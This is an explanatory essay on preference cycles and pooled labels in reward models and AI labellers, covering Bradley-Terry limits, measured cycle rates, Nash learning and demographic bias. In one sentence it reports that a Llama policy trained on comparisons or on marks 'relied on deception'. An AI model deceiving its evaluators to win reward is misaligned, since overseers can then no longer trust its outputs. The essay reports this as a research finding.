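A reward model can fail even if every label records exactly what the labeller prefers. The labeller may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The reward model gives each answer a single score, and no three scores can match all three preferences. Cycles can come from mixed criteria or from pooling several people's choices, but a single labeller answering a single question can also produce them.

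### The condition on loops

In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores equals the log-odds of the preference, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the chance that one item beats the other. Adding up the gaps around a loop brings every score in once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

The log-odds around any loop, however long, must therefore sum to zero.

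Now suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Each preference has log-odds of 0.85, and the sum is 2.54 instead of zero. No set of scores fits all three, so training has to compromise. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the fitted gaps for the three pairs. With equal numbers of labels per pair, the total cross-entropy loss is proportional to

$$\ln(1+e^x) + \ln(1+e^y) + \ln(1+e^z) - 0.7\,(x+y+z).$$

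The last term is the only one that depends on the labels, and it disappears because $x+y+z$ must be zero. The sum of the remaining terms is smallest when all three gaps are zero, so the three answers get equal scores. They would also get equal scores if the 70% were 55% or 99%. The average loss is 0.69 per comparison, compared with 0.61 for a model that could predict 70% for each pair. Training a policy on these scores doesn't favour any of the answers, so the Kullback-Leibler penalty keeps the policy where it started.

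Equal scores at least favour none of the responses. If one pair is missing from the data, the model fits the remaining labels perfectly but gives a worse result than equal scores would. With labels only for A against B and B against C, the two gaps are 0.85 each, so A scores 1.69 above C. The model therefore predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, although the labeller would have chosen A only 30% of the time.

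| Pair without labels | Fitted order | Model's prediction for that pair | Labeller's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C | A wins 84% | A wins 30% |
| A and B | B, C, A | B wins 84% | B wins 30% |
| B and C | C, A, B | C wins 84% | C wins 30% |

Any of the three answers can rank first, depending on which pair has no labels. Adding some labels for the missing pair only partly corrects this. If A and C are compared half as often as the other pairs, the fit still ranks A above C, with a predicted win rate of 60%. A dataset with only one pair per prompt can't reveal a cycle.

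### When a score exists

The Bradley-Terry model requires a consistent order and also fixes how the gaps between scores add up. A different formula for turning scores into probabilities might relax the second requirement. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, asked what any such formula could achieve. They say that a reward model captures a set of preferences if any answer that beats another more than half the time also gets a higher score, by any margin.

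Their theorem covers any finite set of at least three answers in which no pair is split exactly 50–50. For such a set, a reward model can capture the preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They stated the theorem for majorities of people, but it uses only the preference probabilities, so it applies equally to one AI labeller.

The contradiction described above proves one direction. For the other, suppose there is no cycle. If we start from any answer and keep moving to one that beats the current answer, we never return to an earlier one, so we must eventually reach an answer that nothing beats. With no ties, that answer beats all the others. We give it the top score, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

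Checking for cycles of three is enough, because any longer cycle contains one. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable score exists, but training may not find it. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. There is no cycle, and A should rank first. But if each pair is sampled equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by their average win rate, which is 51% for A and 74% for B, so B gets the highest score. A reward model can therefore rank answers in the wrong order even without a cycle when some preferences are much stronger than others.

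### How often labellers produce cycles

A natural baseline for the rate of cycles is a labeller that flips a coin for every pair. Three coin flips have eight equally likely outcomes, and two of them are cycles, one in each direction, so 25% of triples would be cyclic. This baseline applies only if the labeller has to choose. If ties are allowed, three comparisons have 27 possible outcomes. Fourteen of these contradict every ranking, even one with ties, but only two are strict cycles. The other 12 include A tying with B, B tying with C, and A beating C.

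*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared four sets of three chatbots on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now old, compared the three answers to each instruction in pairs. The software showed each labeller every pair in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the probabilities.

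GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on the set of chatbots, and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%, which looks close to coin-flipping. In these figures, any average between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie. When Xu and colleagues counted without ties, GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 0.25% to 2.9% of instructions and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 0.25% to 2.0%.

The weaker labeller's apparent inconsistency therefore came almost entirely from ties. GPT-3.5-Turbo had such a strong order bias that its two answers often cancelled out, leaving an average near 0.5. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for length, decided the remaining comparisons. Fixed biases don't create cycles, so a low cycle rate is not evidence that the labels are right. For example, a labeller that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle.

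In 2026, several studies measured cycles with other labellers and material. One of them, by Gupta and Kumar, compared summaries from eight systems. Their prompt required a choice of A or B, and they asked about each pair three times, so ties were impossible and the results can be compared directly with the 25% expected from random choices. Between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic, depending on the labeller and the criterion.

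Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters which of two households seeking help with housing was more vulnerable, and which of two emergency patients needed attention first. They report a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. With hundreds of items, at most about 25% of triples can be cyclic, so the cyclic share is roughly (1 − coefficient) / 4. The coefficients ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, which correspond to about 5% and 2% of triples. These percentages are approximate because the prompts allowed ties and the paper doesn't explain how it counted them.

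*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports much higher cycle rates for long answers to factual questions, with 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These rates seem to exclude triples in which the first two comparisons already rule out a cycle. For example, if B beats both A and C, there can't be a cycle whichever of A and C wins. With those triples excluded, choosing at random would produce cycles in 50% of triples instead of 25%. If that reading is right and the answers came in random order, the reported rates correspond to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples.

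| Material | Labellers | Rate as reported | Strictly cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to AlpacaEval instructions | GPT-4-Turbo | 4–8%, counting ties | 0.25–2.9% |
| Answers to AlpacaEval instructions | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23%, counting ties | 0.25–2.0% |
| Summaries of articles | Four models | 0.8–4.1% | 0.8–4.1% |
| Households and patients | Three small models | Consistency of 0.79–0.93 | About 2–5% |
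| Long answers to questions | Three models | 4.7–15.3% of a subset | About 2–6% |

On a common footing, the results are similar. A few triples in a hundred are cyclic, far fewer than coin-flipping would produce.

Some larger figures measure something else. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports non-transitivity of 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, which is the share of answers that belong to any inconsistent group. The paper counts a pair as a tie if the verdict changes with the order of the two answers, and a few such ties can put many answers in one group. For example, if A beats B and C ties with both, all three answers count as inconsistent.

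Gupta and Kumar also found at least one cycle in 33% to 67% of documents. This is compatible with a rate of a few percent of triples, because eight summaries form 56 triples, so a rate of 2% means about one cycle per document on average. A single verdict can also create several cycles. If a labeller ranks eight summaries consistently except that it prefers the last to the first, each of the six summaries in between forms a cycle with those two. Reversing the preference between two neighbours in the ranking creates no cycles, because the result is another consistent ranking.

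The cycles were unevenly spread across documents. The median document had zero or one cycle. On the worst document for Mistral-Small, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic, more than coin flips would produce on average.

### Noise or a real cycle

A labeller that follows a single ranking but makes random mistakes can also produce cycles. Suppose three answers have evenly spaced true scores, and the labeller judges each pair once, with choice probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. The chance of a cycle is 25% if the scores are equal, 21% if neighbouring scores are 0.5 apart, 13% if they are 1 apart and 3% if they are 2 apart. The measured rates therefore don't prove that any labeller has preferences a single score can't represent.

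Repeating the comparisons can separate the two explanations. A cycle can run in either direction, and the ratio between the chances of the two directions is

$$\frac{P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A)}{P(B \succ A)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(A \succ C)},$$

which is the exponential of the log-odds summed around the loop. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the sum is zero and both directions are equally likely, whatever the scores. In the 70% example, 34% of repetitions would give the cycle in one direction and only 3% in the other. A cycle that keeps running the same way isn't random noise, although it may still be a mistake that the labeller makes every time.

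None of these studies ran this test, but they offer indirect evidence. Cycles are most common among answers of similar quality. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-Turbo's rate of strict cycles was 0.25% when the three chatbots differed clearly in ability and 2.9% when they were closely matched. Gupta and Kumar found cycles in the largest number of documents when they asked about fluency, on which the summaries hardly differed.

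Order bias accounts for many of the violations. For the closely matched chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same three verdicts in both orders on 217 of the 805 instructions. Only one of the 68 violations, counting ties, occurred on those instructions, and the other 67 involved at least one pair whose verdict changed with the order. Averaging the two orders for such a pair gives a preference near 0.5, so small differences decide which side of 0.5 it falls on. Xu and colleagues argue that the remaining violations come from criteria that shift from pair to pair, but one case in 217 is weak evidence for this.

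When the labeller reasoned in writing, its verdicts depended less on the order of the responses, but its preferences became less consistent with one another. The number of instructions with the same verdicts in both orders rose from 217 to 301, while transitivity violations rose from 68 to 153 and strict cycles from 23 to 47. The overconfidence that written reasoning causes may also explain this. If each verdict is close to 0 or 1, a weak preference counts as much as a strong one, and averaging two conflicting verdicts no longer shows which was stronger. A checklist without reasoning made little difference, with 64 violations.

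Xu and colleagues also compared 20 chatbots with one another by averaging the preferences over all 805 instructions, and found no strict cycle. When they instead used one randomly chosen order and one call per pair, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B, but this cycle was evidently noise.

The averages still didn't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were level at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 68% of the time, but it won 72%. A different formula for the probabilities could account for a discrepancy like this, but a cycle is impossible under any formula that ranks the models by a single score.

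The lack of cycles among chatbots is weaker evidence about reward models than it seems. A reward model scores answers to the same prompt, while comparisons between chatbots average over many prompts. Averaging hides cycles that run in different directions on different prompts, so the lack of cycles among chatbots rules out only a cycle that most prompts share.

Pokharel and colleagues measured how the share of triples that are cyclic changes with the number of items, $n$. In a simple model with evenly spaced scores and random mistakes, cycles occur almost only among close neighbours, so their number grows in proportion to $n$. The number of triples grows with $n^3$, so the cyclic share should fall in proportion to $1/n^2$. In the real data, the share stayed about the same, and they conclude that the models' mistakes don't follow this pattern. But they varied $n$ by drawing random subsets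 of the same households or patients, and a random subset has, on average, the same share of cyclic triples as the full set, whatever caused the cycles. The result is a reason to reject evenly spaced scores, but not to reject a single ranking.

The best evidence for a lasting contradiction comes from asking models for amounts instead of choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six recent models a description of what a person wants from a flight, an apartment or a hotel. The models then estimated either the most the person would pay for an item or how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If moving from flight A to B is worth $40 and from B to C is worth $30, then moving from A to C should be worth $70. As with log-odds, a single set of values can fit all the answers exactly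 when the differences around every loop add up to zero.

Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, so their statistical test could allow for random variation between answers. They ran the test separately for nine combinations of a product and a description. Five models failed the test in all nine, and Qwen 3.6 failed in four. The best-fitting set of values differed from the models' average answers by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels.

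Most of the disagreement was between pricing two items separately and comparing them directly, which gave significantly different results in 42% to 88% of cases. When only comparisons were used, comparing two items directly gave a different answer from adding up two comparisons through a third item in 6% to 69% of cases, depending on the model, but it clearly pointed to the opposite choice in at most 4 of 96. Each model's answers were mostly consistent about which item was better, but much less consistent about how much better it was. A reward model trained on these judgements would therefore get the size of many preferences wrong, but would rank fewer pairs in the wrong order.

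People's preferences can form cycles too. In the research Ford and colleagues review, these cycles occur mostly among items of nearly equal value, and clear violations of transitivity are rare once the analysis allows for random variation.

### Training as a game between two policies

Direct preference optimisation has the same limit as a reward model. To represent a cycle, a training method has to model the comparisons directly. A preference model takes a prompt and two answers and outputs the probability that one answer beats the other. Because it doesn't score answers individually, it can learn a 70% probability that each of the three answers in the loop beats the next.

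But a policy needs a goal, and "the best answer" has no meaning when every answer loses to another. Nash learning, which Google DeepMind introduced, sets the goal through a two-player game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each tries to make its answer the preferred one. As Liu, Long and colleagues write it, training looks for the policy that does best against its most damaging opponent:

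$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its policy alone. In the 70% example, the rows of this table give each answer's chance of winning:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |

A policy that always gives answer A loses 70% of the time to one that always gives C. A policy that gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each loses to C 55% of the time. Only a policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins 50% of the time against every policy, since $(50 + 70 + 30)/3 = 50$.

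Unequal preferences change the shares in a way that isn't obvious. If A beats B 90% of the time, while B beats C and C beats A only 60% of the time each, the equilibrium is to give C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each. C has the largest share because B, the only answer that beats it, is too risky to give often when it loses to A 90% of the time.

If one answer beats every other, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer, even if the others form a cycle. In an example from Liu, Long and colleagues, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats them 53%, 52% and 51% of the time, so the policy always gives the fourth. They prove that, without ties, the equilibrium settles on a single answer only when one answer beats every other.

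### How self-play searches for the equilibrium

In self-play, a policy competes against a copy of itself. Each answer's reward is its chance of beating an answer drawn from the current policy, so the reward changes as the policy does. For example, a policy might start with A at 50% and B and C at 25% each. Each round of training multiplies each answer's probability by its win rate against the current policy, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 100%.

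| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 22% | 24% | 55% |
| 20 | 21% | 60% | 18% |
| 30 | 67% | 16% | 17% |

At first C spreads because it beats the common answer A. Then B spreads because it beats C, and then A returns. The policy circles the equilibrium and moves further from it with each cycle. But each answer's average share over the first 30 rounds is between 31% and 35%, close to the equilibrium, so the average of past policies is a better result than the latest policy. The Kullback-Leibler penalty, which Nash learning applies to both players, can also dampen the circling.

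The penalty also narrows the difference between the game and ordinary RLHF. Liu, Long and colleagues analyse the limit as the penalty goes to zero, where a policy trained on scores gives only the highest-scoring answer, while the game can still produce several. With a nonzero penalty, a policy trained on scores keeps some variety too. In the 70% example, the fitted scores are equal, so the policy keeps its original mixture.

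### What comparisons cost and what they have achieved

The main drawback is the number of comparisons needed, because pairs increase much faster than answers. A trained preference model takes less compute to run than a large labeller, but it learns from a fixed set of old comparisons, so it can become outdated just as a reward model can.

Comparing every answer with one reference answer reduces the number of comparisons. But a fixed reference creates a single ranking again, and the choice of reference can decide the result. In the 70% example, C comes first if the reference is A, and A comes first if the reference is B. Xu and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they ranked their 20 chatbots by win rate against a single opponent, trying each chatbot in turn as the opponent. Only 20% kept the same rank throughout. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues chose the reference at random for each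 group, which averages out the effect over many prompts.

Choosing opponents by their current rating requires fewer comparisons. Xu and colleagues ranked each new chatbot by matching it with a few others of similar strength. The number of opponents grows with the logarithm of the number of chatbots, so a new chatbot joining 20 others needs five opponents instead of 20. The resulting ranking agreed with people's about as well as one based on every possible pairing.

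Liu, Long and colleagues prove that Nash learning has advantages, but their proofs concern the equilibrium, not what a finite training run reaches. In an experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, a Llama policy did far better on technical prompts after training on comparisons than after training on marks, but both versions relied on deception.

A higher score after training on comparisons doesn't show that cycles were the problem, because the labeller may simply judge better when it sees two answers side by side. To show that cycles matter, researchers would have to find prompts on which the labeller's preferences form a clear cycle, train one policy on scores and another on the game, and compare their answers to those prompts.

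### Reasons to keep a single score

Most cycles seem to involve answers that are almost equally good, so ranking them in the wrong order does little harm. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 52% of the time, a policy that settles on A loses to C only 52% of the time. Cycles among poor answers do even less harm, because training moves the policy away from all of them. In the example with a fourth answer that beats the other three, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair also ranks the fourth answer first.

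A single score also filters out random mistakes in the labels, as it did in Lin and colleagues' grid worlds. Eight answers form 28 pairs, each with its own preference probability, but their scores have only seven independent gaps, so each gap is estimated from many labels. A preference model that can represent any cycle can also learn one from a few wrong labels, and the game's solution would then depend on that cycle as if it were a real preference.

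Attempts to use or repair cycles have so far had little effect. Gupta and Kumar ranked the eight summarising systems with a method that removes every cycle by reversing as few verdicts as possible. Compared with ranking by win rate, this brought one of the 28 pairs of systems into agreement with human marks for Llama 3.1, took one out of agreement for GPT-4o-mini, and made no difference for the other two labellers. The test is limited because each ranking already averaged over 30 documents.

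Yu and colleagues removed inconsistent labels before training a smaller labeller on Qwen2.5-Max's choices. They ordered the answers in each inconsistent group by number of wins and dropped the labels that contradicted this order, which left about 80% of the data. The share of answers in inconsistent groups fell from 64% to 51%, as expected after training on consistent labels, but agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

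Xu and colleagues got a ranking of the 20 chatbots closer to people's ranking when they fitted Bradley-Terry scores to all pairings than when they compared each chatbot with one fixed opponent. After a correction for answer length, the rank correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. The improvement came from more varied comparisons, and each chatbot still had a single score.

Two things could weaken this case. The answers compared in RLAIF usually come from the same policy, so they resemble answers from closely matched chatbots, and their cycle rate is probably towards the upper end of the measured range. Training also pushes the policy towards answers that the reward overrates, so a rare cycle could matter more during training than its share of a fixed test set suggests.

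Developers can check for preference cycles before training. Comparing three answers to each of 200 prompts, with every pair shown in both orders, takes 1,200 queries and costs $36 at the price per label that Lee and colleagues estimated. Prompts where all three preferences are strong and form a cycle are worth querying again and having a person review. If such cycles are rare or disappear when the queries are repeated, a preference model offers little advantage over a single score.

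## One label for several criteria or several people

In Müller and Kudenko's example, a robot arm that has to open a drawer loses its grip, and the right preference label may depend on whether a firm grip or progress matters more. More accurate labelling doesn't settle this. For their own reference labels, Müller and Kudenko put progress first and used the gripper's position only to break ties.

A strict rule like theirs gives a consistent ranking, but a more natural rule may not. For example, a labeller might judge by progress when the difference is clear, and by grip when the drawer positions are within 1.5 cm of each other.

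| State | Distance left to open | Grip |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 cm | Firm |
| B | 9 cm | Loose |
| C | 8 cm | None |

A beats B and B beats C on grip, but C beats A on progress because it is 2 cm ahead. Each judgement is sensible, but together they form a preference cycle. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe merging several criteria into one judgement as one of the most common causes of cycles, citing 1969 work by the psychologist Amos Tversky.

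### Consistent people, inconsistent majorities

Pooling the labels of several people can have the same effect, even if each person is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people rank three answers:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, although no individual's preferences do. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in the 18th century. The same cycle arises if the three people are replaced by three criteria and one labeller picks whichever answer in each pair wins on most of them.

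Each majority is two to one, so the best-fitting scores are equal, as in the 70% example, and training learns nothing from the labels.

Such cycles needn't be common. If three people each ranked three answers at random, their majority preferences would form a cycle 5.6% of the time, rising to about 8.8% for a very large group. But a pooled score can give surprising results even without a cycle.

### What a pooled score measures

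Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the labeller was, which criterion they applied or even the day of the week. They prove that, even with hidden context, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate, known in voting theory as the Borda count.

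Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. If every pair appears equally often, the loss is lowest when each answer $y$ satisfies

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma(r_y - r_z) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z).$$

The left side adds up the win rates the model predicts for $y$, and the right side adds up the observed ones. If we add ½ to both sides to count a comparison of $y$ with itself, the left side becomes the same increasing function of $r_y$ for every answer. So the answer with the higher average win rate must have the higher score.

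For example, people might disagree about how to rank a short, a medium and a long answer to the same question. Fifty-five percent rank them short, medium, long. The other 45% find the short answer useless and rank them medium, long, short.

| Answer | Beats short | Beats medium | Beats long | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Medium | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
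| Long | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

A majority ranks the short answer first, so it beats each of the others, but the medium answer gets the highest score. The model predicts that the medium answer beats the short one 63% of the time, but the true figure is 45%.

That may be a good outcome. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, and nobody here ranks the medium answer last. Critics object that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

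The result depends on choices developers may not realise they are making. Without the long answer, which nobody ranks first, the short answer would win. Rounding each pair to its majority choice before fitting would also put the short answer first. Each near-copy of the long answer also helps the medium answer by giving it another easy win. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to define how close two answers are.

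Labellers can also exploit the rule. If the 55% falsely ranked the medium answer last, the averages would become 55% for short, 45% for medium and 50% for long, and their favourite would win.

The proof assumes that each answer can have any score. A real reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a model with this restriction can score one answer below another even when every labeller prefers the first.

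### Strong preferences count no more than weak ones

In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave it out, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the few who need the money.

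Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 50. The average benefit is $0.2 \times 50 - 0.8 \times 1 = 9.2$, so the chatbot should mention the grant. If the 20% gained only 2 points, the average would be −0.4, and it shouldn't. In both cases 80% of the labels favor leaving the grant out, so no method can distinguish the two cases using these labels alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons with hidden context can't always reveal which answer has the higher average benefit.

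If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the pooled scores generally rank answers by average benefit. Errors in the ranking come from answers that matter much more to some people than to others.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of mixed criteria using Anthropic's human preference data, in which one set of labels marks the more helpful answer and the other marks the more harmless one. They trained reward models on each set and on both together, then checked how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

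| Training labels | Harmful answer scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, spread of scores, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, spread of scores, low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use the method they propose, which gives each answer a probability for every possible score. A wide distribution suggests that labels for similar answers conflict. Judging an answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution penalises answers that are very good by one criterion and very bad by the other. The improvement came from using this low percentile, since the average of the same distribution did worse than an ordinary score. They tested the reward models but didn't train policies with them.

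The model trained only on harmlessness labels still made far fewer of these mistakes. Training a separate reward model for each criterion would therefore be a natural solution, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this requires knowing which criterion produced each label. That can be impossible with human labellers, who may read the same instructions differently. It is easier in RLAIF, because the developer writes the criterion into the prompt. In Constitutional AI, for example, the software could have stored each label with the principle it drew for that comparison.

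### A more detailed reward model doesn't remove disagreement

A richer representation of each answer may not help a reward model fit mixed preferences better. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split a reward model's avoidable loss into the part that comes from treating different answers as if they were the same and the part that comes from preferences no single score can fit. They prove that as the representation gets richer, their lower bound on the first part falls while their lower bound on the second rises.

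In their example, three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next two thirds of the time. If the representation can't distinguish the first answer from the third, the two must share a score, and the model can't predict which of them wins. If it can distinguish all three, no set of scores fits the cycle. In both cases the best fit predicts 50% for every pair, with an avoidable loss of about 0.057 per comparison, so the extra detail changes only the reason for the loss.

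In experiments with people's preferences among jokes, kinds of sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues found the same shift from one kind of loss to the other. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. With the best possible scores, adding detail couldn't increase the loss, because a more detailed model could give the same scores as a less detailed one. The increase therefore probably comes from how the researchers fitted or restricted the scores. Even so, once most of the remaining loss comes from disagreement, a larger reward model won't help unless it also receives the missing context, such as who is judging or by which criterion.

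### Whose preferences an AI labeller supplies

Replacing many human labellers with one AI labeller hides their disagreement without resolving it. In the Pell Grant example, pooled human labels at least record that 20% of users want the information. If an AI labeller always gave the majority's answer, its labels would not record that minority.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, measured whose judgements language models reproduce. They used 43,402 ratings in which 971 people scored how polite, intimate or offensive a text was on a five-point scale. They compared the distribution of ratings in each demographic group with the probabilities that 23 open models gave to the five options.

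When the prompt mentioned no group, the models' ratings matched those of White and college-educated raters best, and those of men and women about equally well. Among models trained to follow instructions, the average match on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.047 higher with White raters than with Black raters, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one step. The gap was 0.089 for base models, which are trained only to predict text. The models rated texts one at a time, so their biases could differ when they compare texts.

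Values may also differ between the people who build AI and those who use it. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) compared how models prioritise responsible AI values with how AI practitioners and a representative US sample do. Larger models tended to correlate more closely with the practitioners than smaller ones did.

Telling the labeller whose view to take is an obvious fix, but it had mixed results when Occhipinti and colleagues added profiles such as "Black" or "woman" to the prompt. Base models matched every group better, but instruction-following models moved further from several of the groups they were supposed to represent. When these models rated offensiveness, their match with Black raters fell by 0.074 and with Black women by 0.087.

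The models seemed to follow stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the texts 0.052 more offensive than average, but giving the models a Black rater's profile raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet a woman's profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian raters found emails less polite than average, but an Asian rater's profile made the models rate them as more polite.

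### Several orderings in one model

A single model's choices may also mix several rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young tested this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026), using seven open models and four sets of 50 items. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, or which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each model judged every pair repeatedly, with four wordings of the question, the options in both orders, and random option labels.

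They first tested whether one score per item, plus independent random noise, could explain the choices. If it could, then whenever A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. In nearly all cases, the language models broke this rule more often than chance could explain. Keeping the wording and order the same didn't remove the violations. In one violation, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

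Preferences can fail this test without forming a cycle. Those about short, medium and long answers fail it even though the majority ranks the three in a clear order.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five hidden orderings. For each choice, it draws ordering $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and applies that ordering's scores $\theta$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})\right].$$

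The term $\alpha_k$ is the chance of a purely random choice. The table shows the effective number of orderings, which is 2 if two orderings have equal weight and close to 1 if one has nearly all the weight. An asterisk marks a fit that didn't converge well.

| Model | Whom to hit | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
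| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

A model with more orderings can fit any data better, so the important test is how well it predicts pairs it hasn't seen. Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The model with several orderings matched or beat a single ordering in most cases. Its error fell most for the car dilemmas and the half-lives. There was little or no gain for jokes and populations, even though OLMo 3 had almost five orderings for populations, so the number of orderings alone is weak evidence.

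Several orderings also don't necessarily reflect several sets of values. In ranking the 50 cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. This is a factual confusion that appears in some answers and not others. The fit can't fully distinguish separate orderings from errors that are correlated across items.

Chawla and colleagues also had human choices for the car dilemmas. About 59% of the weight went to an ordering that protected children and pregnant women, and 26% to one that protected doctors, executives and other people of high status. Gemma 4 had a single ordering, similar to the human one with the larger weight (rank correlation 0.68). If Gemma 4 were used as a labeller, its labels would be consistent but would leave out the human ordering that protected people of high status.

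### Separate labels for each criterion

The simplest remedy for mixed criteria is to ask about each criterion in a separate prompt, fit a score for each, and combine the scores. Adding the scores with fixed weights gives every answer one number, so the combined ranking can't contain a cycle. Comparing answers two at a time by how many criteria each wins can produce a cycle, as with Ana, Ben and Chloe.

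The scores need a common scale before anyone adds them. In the Bradley-Terry model, the size of a gap depends on how consistently the labeller chooses. If one answer wins on spelling 95% of the time and another wins on tone 60% of the time, the gaps are 2.94 and 0.41. An unweighted sum would give spelling about seven times the influence of tone, though spelling may simply be easier to judge.

There are other ways to combine scores, and they can lead to different choices. Suppose a labeller marks three answers out of 10:

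| Answer | Helpful | Harmless | Average | Lower mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| R | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

P has the highest average mark, and Q has the highest minimum mark. If the rule is to choose the most helpful answer with a harmlessness mark of at least 5, the choice is R.

### A reward for each group

When people disagree, developers can train several reward models. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that group labellers by demographics or by patterns in their choices and fit a reward model to each group. Another method fits a small set of reward models, without defining groups, so that their combined choices reproduce the observed split. In the example with answers of different lengths, one reward model would favour short answers and carry 55% of the weight, and the other would favour medium ones.

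A chatbot could then offer both answers, look for one that both groups accept, or use the reward that suits the user. It could also sample from the two policies in proportion to their weights. Halpern and colleagues warn that tailoring answers to each user could narrow the information people receive and reinforce what they already think.

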